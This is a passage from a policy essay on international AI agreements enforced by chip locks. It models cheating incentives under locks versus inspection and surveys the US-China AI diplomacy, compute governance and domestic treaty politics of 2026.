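Chip locks can make a state's right to leave an agreement meaningless, even if no one threatens force. If the chips can be unlocked only with the other states' signatures, a government could withdraw legally and still own chips that enforce the agreement's rules. It would have to bargain for their release, break the locks or replace the chips. Governments that foresaw this might refuse to sign, or keep a secret reserve of unlocked chips.

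A delayed release would be easier to accept. Manufacturers could build a withdrawal rule into every chip. When the owner's government signed a notice, the chip would start a 12-month countdown, after which it would follow only that government's rules. The old limits would stay in force until then. Nobody could be allowed to shorten the wait, so the chip would need a clock that its owner could not speed up.

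It would also need a way to prevent a secret countdown. Each chip could include the state of its countdown in a signed monthly report. Other states would then lose at most about a month of their warning, and could treat a missing report as a notice. This would be better than requiring them to sign a receipt before the countdown could begin, because they could trap the leaver by refusing. If a government cancelled its notice, the countdown should return to the full 12 months. Otherwise a state could run it down to the last day and leave it there, as North Korea in effect did.

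Such a promise would still bind a government, but only for a limited time. It rules out the sudden breakout that rivals fear most. In Gan's scenario, a follower that left two years into the pause could catch up with the leader in less than six months. If the locks held, 12 months' notice would extend that to nearly 18 months from the announcement. But a lock on chips does not stop a government from building data centres, improving its algorithms or making unlocked chips in the meantime, so inspections would have to continue throughout the notice period. Aarne and Petrie mention another safeguard against gradual exit, spreading the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone.

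The other members also need to know when the restrictions on their own chips will end. If they took two months to decide and then gave notice, the departing state would have a two-month head start. To prevent this, the agreement could start every member's countdown as soon as one gave notice. That would suit a pact between two rivals, which ends anyway if either leaves. In a larger agreement, it would let any member end restraint for all the others.

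Finally, the states would have to agree on what happens to a leaver's signing key, as the American claim of 2020 shows. If the key stayed valid everywhere, a country that had left could veto new rules for the remaining members. If the others cancelled it immediately, they could impose harsher rules on the leaver's chips during its last 12 months in the agreement. The fairest solution is probably to cancel the key for everyone else's chips and freeze the rules on the leaver's own. Any software repair to those chips would then need the leaver's consent, and a government about to regain control of them might refuse a repair if the flaw was useful to it.

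## Whether a lock holds an agreement together better than inspection

States might tolerate locks that misfire or make an agreement harder to leave if the locks also made it last longer. Aarne and Petrie examined this with a small mathematical model and concluded that an agreement would probably hold better if chips only proved compliance, rather than enforcing the rules, and governments dealt with any violations themselves.

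*Against racing to AGI* describes enforcement, unlike verification, as making defection less worthwhile. In the model, however, fast verification does this too, because it lets the other side respond.

### A race between two blocs

Two blocs have an agreement that preserves the current balance of power, and each values the agreement at 1. If one secretly breaks it, the other abandons it when it finds out, and they race. Winning the race is worth *U*. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and otherwise the bloc that cheated first wins with probability *q*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating is therefore worth *U*(1 − *p*)*q* on average, and the agreement is stable when this is less than 1.

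If *U* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.1, cheating is worth 1.35*q*, so the agreement is stable as long as *q* is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection could keep *q* well below that level. But if *U* is 2, cheating is worth 1.8*q*, and *q* has to stay below 0.56, so a small head start could be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Once *U* exceeds about 2.2, cheating is worthwhile even without a head start.

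The result therefore depends heavily on *U*, which nobody can measure. A state that mainly wanted to keep what it had would have a *U* near 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would have a *U* between 2 and 10. *p* is also a guess. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous and could lead to war.

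If catastrophe is likely enough, cheating is a bad bet even for a state that is certain to win the race. Setting *q* to 1 gives *U*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*U*. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as *p* > 1/*U*, which does not follow from their inequality. The two formulas agree only when *U* is 2.

| Value of winning, *U* | Highest stable *q* when *p* = 0.1 | Correct *p* for stability at any *q* | Printed threshold, 1/*U* |
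|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The mistake is most serious when winning is worth a lot. With *U* = 3 and *p* = 0.4, the printed formula implies that no head start could make cheating worthwhile. But a cheater with a 90% chance of winning could expect a payoff of 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62, well above the value of the agreement. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 result, which comes from the correct inequality.

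Even the corrected threshold is somewhat optimistic. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state with an overwhelming lead could give up part of that lead to proceed more carefully. That would lower *p* and make cheating attractive again.

### When only one side is free

The case for inspection is that it keeps *q* close to 0.5. Suppose a cheater starts a forbidden training run and its rival finds out a week later. The rival's chips have no locks, so it can start its own run the same day, and the cheater gains only a week.

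Suppose both sides have locked chips and the cheater has secretly found a way to unlock its own. The rival again finds out after a week, but its chips still enforce the old rules. To change or escape those rules, it needs either the cheater's signature or its own way around the locks, which might take six months to find. Let *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, and suppose a one-week lead gives the cheater a 52% chance of winning and a six-month lead gives it 80%. Cheating is then worth 0.70 under inspection and 1.08 under locks, so in this example only inspection deters the cheater.

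A state that broke the locks on its chips would gain a smaller lead if technicians had to open each casing by hand than if a software flaw unlocked them all at once. States could reduce the danger by agreeing on a way to release everyone's chips after a proven breach, though a cheater with a veto could dispute the proof. A 12-month withdrawal period would be far too long for the states that had been cheated.

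### Adding the chance that cheating fails

The model leaves out the main benefit of a lock, which is that most attempts to break it may fail. The following extension, which is not part of Aarne and Petrie's analysis, adds this benefit.

Suppose a covert attempt has a 20% chance of success, and success gives the cheater a 90% chance of winning. If the attempt fails, the agreement continues, but the cheater loses a share *c* of its value. With *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, success is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.215. The attempt is then worth 0.2 × 1.215 + 0.8 × (1 − *c*), or 1.043 − 0.8*c*. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so the cheater does better by trying unless failure would take away more than about 5% of the agreement's value.

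The penalty for failure might be much smaller than that. Engineers could study a few chips in a secret laboratory, and if they found no flaw, other states might never know they had tried. If failure carried no penalty, even a 1% chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile. A stronger lock would lower the penalty needed for deterrence. If only 2% of attempts succeeded, a penalty of 0.4% would be enough.

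States also have to discover failed attempts before they can punish them. If they discovered half, the penalty for each one discovered would have to be about 11% to deter cheating. They could threaten to end the agreement, in which case the cheater would lose 0.325 if an even race followed. A one-in-six chance of discovery would then be enough to deter cheating. But the other side would lose just as much, so it might not carry out the threat over a failed attempt.

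A period of more intrusive inspections would be a more believable penalty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept this to rebuild trust. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend whistleblower programmes for finding hidden data centres, and these might also expose a laboratory trying to break the locks. A lock would therefore work best alongside some of the inspection it was supposed to replace.

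### Idle computing power

Inspection is a poor safeguard if even a brief breach could be decisive. Aarne and Petrie accept that an agreement based only on verification would then be unstable. But if states could check compliance almost continuously, a cheater would have to gain a decisive advantage within hours, which Aarne and Petrie considered implausible in April 2025.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China move their AI chips into data centres that both can audit. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

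An open collapse could be much faster, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues. Plan A would pause software progress from around 2030, while total computing power grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040. The 2040 figure is an extrapolation across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, but it falls within the range that Aarne and Petrie thought implausible.

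*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that the project's forecasters think even a well-run version of a stricter halt could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

Locks would be useful here because they would keep the chips restricted after the political agreement failed, until states broke or replaced the locks. States could also build fewer chips during the pause. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests studying this option, which might be easier to enforce. A contributor to Plan A replies in the comments that the plan deliberately lets computing power grow, because better algorithms can spread to secret projects but chips cannot. A large monitored stock of chips makes hidden clusters less important, but also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous.

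Chips left idle during a pause do not always increase the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that resumes work with more computing power, passes through the later stages faster, and so spends less time exposed to their dangers. In this model, an early pause reduces risk even if nobody learns anything from it, but a pause that begins after month 12.8 increases risk. This assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If the danger rises faster than that, the extra chips could make even an early pause harmful.

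A more dangerous collapse might also discourage cheating. If *p* were 0.2 instead of 0.1, a state with *U* = 1.5 would need more than an 83% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, described both this deterrent and its danger in nuclear disarmament. Former nuclear powers could deter one another from rearming by making it known that they would promptly do the same. But they would also keep plans for rapid rearmament ready, and in a crisis, he warned, "the urge to preempt would dominate." An AI agreement that relied on each side's ability to restart quickly could be just as tense.

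### Unequal rivals, more members and bearable defeats

In the model, the rivals start out equal, but a leader may have less reason to sign. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. With *U* = 1.5, it would join only if *p* were above about 17%. At 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, so the other side would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08. It could probably offer that much and still gain from signing, since racing is worth only 0.27 to the state that is behind.

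Gan finds that equal computing power can make an agreement harder to keep, even though it makes the agreement easier to sign. In his scenario, the follower at first needs 12 months to catch up. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

A third member would give a cheater another rival to beat but also more to win. If equal states value resources strictly in proportion to their amount, these effects cancel out. However, each added member is another government that might misjudge its chances. Suppose each state has an independent 2% chance per year of deciding to cheat. An agreement between two states would then have a 67% chance of lasting ten years without any member trying to cheat, while one among ten states would have a 13% chance.

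The assumption that losing is worth nothing matters most. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that this makes racing more tempting. If defeat without catastrophe were worth 0.5, the highest stable *q* in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

Inspection deters cheating through the threat that the other state will race in response, and that threat is also weaker if the state could live with losing. The victim of cheating will always join the race if losing is as bad as extinction, but otherwise it might prefer losing to racing. Gan tested his agreement using the risks in his scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe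 enough for the leader's threat to be believable, but by month 10.4 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

This reverses a conclusion of the two-bloc model, in which a higher risk of catastrophe always makes agreements more stable. It is also a good argument for locks, because a working lock does not depend on anyone's willingness to join a disastrous race.

### How much rivals are allowed to see

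Inspection can also fail because states will not allow enough of it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors need a good enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it, but must not learn so much that their own government would gain by exploiting the information. Suppose deterrence requires a 70% chance of detection, but any access that gives inspectors more than a 50% chance would make the inspected state unsafe. No level of access then satisfies both sides, even if both would benefit from an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

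Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other countries enough, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to ensure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers were more successful at limiting the construction of large warships, which they could monitor through spying alone.

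Inspecting an AI data centre for evidence that its owner has obeyed the rules could also expose model weights, commercial secrets and military work. Guarantee processors could reduce this problem by issuing receipts that reveal only limited information, whether or not they also blocked forbidden runs. Even with locks, inspectors would need some access to check the casings.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states need more monitoring when cheating is more likely to succeed and when success brings a larger advantage. A lock makes cheating less likely to succeed, but it can also increase the advantage from success, because the complying state's chips stay restricted. A lock would therefore allow less intrusive inspections only if breaking it gave the cheater no more than a modest lead, for instance because engineers had to unlock the chips one at a time.

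## What governments have accepted and refused

No government has publicly agreed to let another state license, veto or switch off its AI chips, or to accept the regular inspections that an agreement without such controls would need. During 2026 the United States and China began official talks about AI risks, and the US government took much firmer control of American AI companies. Neither step gave any government power over another country's AI program.

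### What Washington and Beijing say

American officials have repeatedly rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, did so at the UN Security Council in September 2025 and at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarises his theme in New Delhi as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". MeriTalk reported that the summit's declaration favoured "industry-led voluntary measures". The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had concentrated on safety. In September 2026 all the G20 members, including China, endorsed a non-binding, American-backed text that recommends light regulation and no new regulators. The G20 Research Group's copy of *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued at the same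 time, opens with AI's benefits for productivity and growth.

The Trump administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss guardrails because the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had an advanced industry, according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). He later promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would open a dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes both statements.

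In September Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). When Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On regulating advanced AI, however, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is," as quoted in Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

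Bessent said on 10 November that in the dialogue the two sides would compare methods for testing models before release and warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the alert channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

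Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Shortly before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in the same city, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump evidently distinguishes a limited understanding with one rival from rules written by an international body.

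China talks much more favourably about global governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 said every country should have an equal right to develop AI and criticised the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These proposals would give China more say in the rules and weaken the case for American export controls, but they do not offer anyone a veto over Chinese training runs.

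### From voluntary pledge to foreign control

The weakest current measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed it on 29 September 2026. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", which means it is not legally binding.

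The administration had already shown that it could compel AI companies as well as make requests of them. On 12 June it used export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took this as evidence of a wider policy. In October, Lawfare reached a similar view in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

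A government can control its own firms without binding itself. Washington allowed Anthropic's models to return on 1 July, 19 days after it had stopped them, and no other state had a say in either decision. The episode is still relevant to an international agreement, because a government must be able to restrain its companies to keep a promise to limit them. But a rival would learn only that Washington could comply with an agreement, not that it would keep complying.

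Britain's plan involves other governments but requires less of them. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. It mentions no computation limits, chip controls or penalties. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs the United States and China on board.

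The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, because no member government can waive it alone. But the members share a parliament and a court, and they are not military rivals. The table lists these measures with the two kinds of commitment that states have not accepted.

| Measure | Whom it limits | Who can lift it | Power it gives a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies | Each company, for itself | None |
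| US-China dialogue and alert channel | Nobody | Either government | Whatever information the other shares |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Developers, through agreed principles | Each government, for its own firms | Grounds for criticism |
| June 2026 withdrawal order | One company | The US government | None |
| EU AI Act | Companies selling in the EU | The EU's institutions jointly | A share in decisions, for members only |
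| Inspected limit on training (not accepted) | States | Any state that accepts discovery | Evidence of a breach |
| Foreign-held control of chips (not accepted) | States | Only the states holding the keys | A veto |

### What different states would gain or lose

A government's view of a device will depend on how much computing power the government has and whether it expects to gain or lose ground without an agreement. The table compares four kinds of state. It assumes that the devices work and that the United States leads in AI, with China as its closest rival.

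| Device | Leading state | Close rival | Chip-supplying ally | State with little compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Gains a tool against smuggling if it issues them, loses independence if others do | Loses independence unless the leader's chips need its signature too | May become an issuer, but could lose customers to makers of unlocked chips | May get chips that export rules deny it, but could lose them in a dispute |
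| Jointly signed training runs | Gives up the freedom to start its largest projects | Gains a veto and has fewer large projects to lose | Gains influence only if its signature counts | Loses almost nothing, and gains safety but probably no vote |
| Jointly agreed chip rules | Keeps everyday computing but cannot change the rules alone | Faces the same limit as the leader, but must trust the hardware | Gains influence over manufacture, but must admit inspectors to its factories | Keeps permitted uses under rules that others wrote |
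| Joint computing centre | Gains money and equipment, gives up sole control of the best models | Gains access if admitted, falls further behind if not | Gains a seat and perhaps part of the key | Gets some benefits but little control |
| Rival-held shutdown switches | Has the most computing to lose | Gains the most leverage | Could lose sales and cloud services after a shutdown | Could lose rented computing in a quarrel between others |

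The United States has the most to lose from nearly every device. In September, Trump said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leading state might still prefer to negotiate before its rival catches up, and Bessent's remark about China being behind hints at this reasoning. But the remark also suggests that Washington expects to set the terms, which is hard to reconcile with giving China a veto.

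China would benefit most from a veto if it expected to stay behind. If it expected to catch up, it would have less reason to accept foreign locks in exchange for better chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) says export controls were absent from the May summit partly because Beijing feels less urgency about getting relief from them as China builds up its own industry. Export controls may therefore protect the American lead while reducing the value of one of the best things Washington could offer in return for restraint. Chinese chips remain far behind in total computing power, so the offer probably still has some value.

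An ally such as the Netherlands or South Korea has a different kind of power, since leading AI projects depend on its machines or memory chips. It could insist on a signature or a seat in return for cooperation, much as European allies accepted dual-key weapons in return for protection. Its companies would also want to keep selling. Taiwan's chip factories give other countries a reason to care about its security, and a long halt in AI development might weaken that reason.

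Most countries have no large training runs to give up. For them, a limit on training would mainly reduce the danger from projects elsewhere, but it could also make the present hierarchy permanent. Non-nuclear states accepted a similar inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement might have to offer guaranteed access to computing and approved models. China's 28 partnerships suggest demand for such an offer.

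### Military exemptions

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described is broader than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither limits how much computing power a military may own or what models it may train.

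Existing AI laws mostly exempt military uses. The EU's AI Act excludes military and national-security uses, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI does not cover national defence. An agreement on large training runs could hardly include such an exemption, because a military data centre can train the same model as a commercial one. A state could then exempt the secret projects its rivals feared by declaring them military.

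Governments would have trouble closing this gap. *The Closing Window* warns that a state which keeps inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement would reveal whether an AI model was dangerous. They suggest that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and that states could begin with measures that build confidence through openness. They also note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

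The Pentagon has resisted restrictions even from an American supplier. After Anthropic refused to give the military unlimited use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Habtoor Research. Restrictions enforced by China would be much harder for the Pentagon to accept. A small military exemption for a fixed number of chips might be negotiable, but the military would have to reveal how many chips it had.

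### Approval at home

An American president who wanted to accept chip locks would also need domestic support. A formal treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all 100 do. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, three years after President Clinton signed it.

US presidents can make some international agreements without the Senate's approval, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but a promise about chips would also have to bind the companies that own them. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed a compulsory licensing system for AI models in 2026 without authority from an existing or new law, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt. Compulsory locks on privately owned chips would probably raise the same problem. *The Closing Window* lists AI companies' influence among the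 things that could make restraint politically infeasible, but considers that influence reversible.

Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. A technical lock that outlasted the agreement would remove some of a president's freedom to leave. Foreign governments would value this because they worry about what the next administration will do. American senators might object because the lock would constrain that administration.

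China's formal obstacles are smaller. The Standing Committee of its national legislature ratifies important treaties and is unlikely to defy the country's leaders. But the leaders could also reverse its approval easily, so other states would learn little from it.

### What fear might change

The best argument that governments could soon accept more is how quickly the US government has changed its position. In February 2026 it was celebrating its rejection of global governance. By the end of June it had opened talks with China and forced a company to withdraw its best models, despite having long opposed licensing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) linked the case for talks to new models that had found software flaws experts had missed for decades. A serious accident could have a much larger effect than those discoveries.

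The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in a letter to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If American and Chinese leaders came to believe this about their own most advanced projects, each would have a reason to stop whether or not they trusted the other.

The Cuban missile crisis is an encouraging precedent. Within ten months of it, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Fear led them to agree quickly, but only on limits that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

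The same fear could also make states refuse. In the main example of the two-bloc model, the leader signs only if the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%. A breakthrough that raised its chance of winning from 80% to 95% would raise that threshold to about 30%. A single incident might both frighten the leader about its own AI, which would make it more willing to sign, and show it how close it was to a decisive advantage, which would make it less willing.

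An attack could also increase demand for the chips that an agreement would restrict. Burnham announced his proposal after a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department that he suspected AI had enabled. He responded by asking for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Separately, the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. A baseline ruleset could leave existing defensive models running, but a government under attack might want to train better ones. A government that blamed a rival for the attack would be even less likely to let that rival hold a key to its chips.

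Chip locks that could resist a state are probably years away. If an incident happened before then, the United States and China could agree in the following weeks to power down some data centres and exchange inspectors, but even if both were willing, they could not put each other's chips under a working lock.
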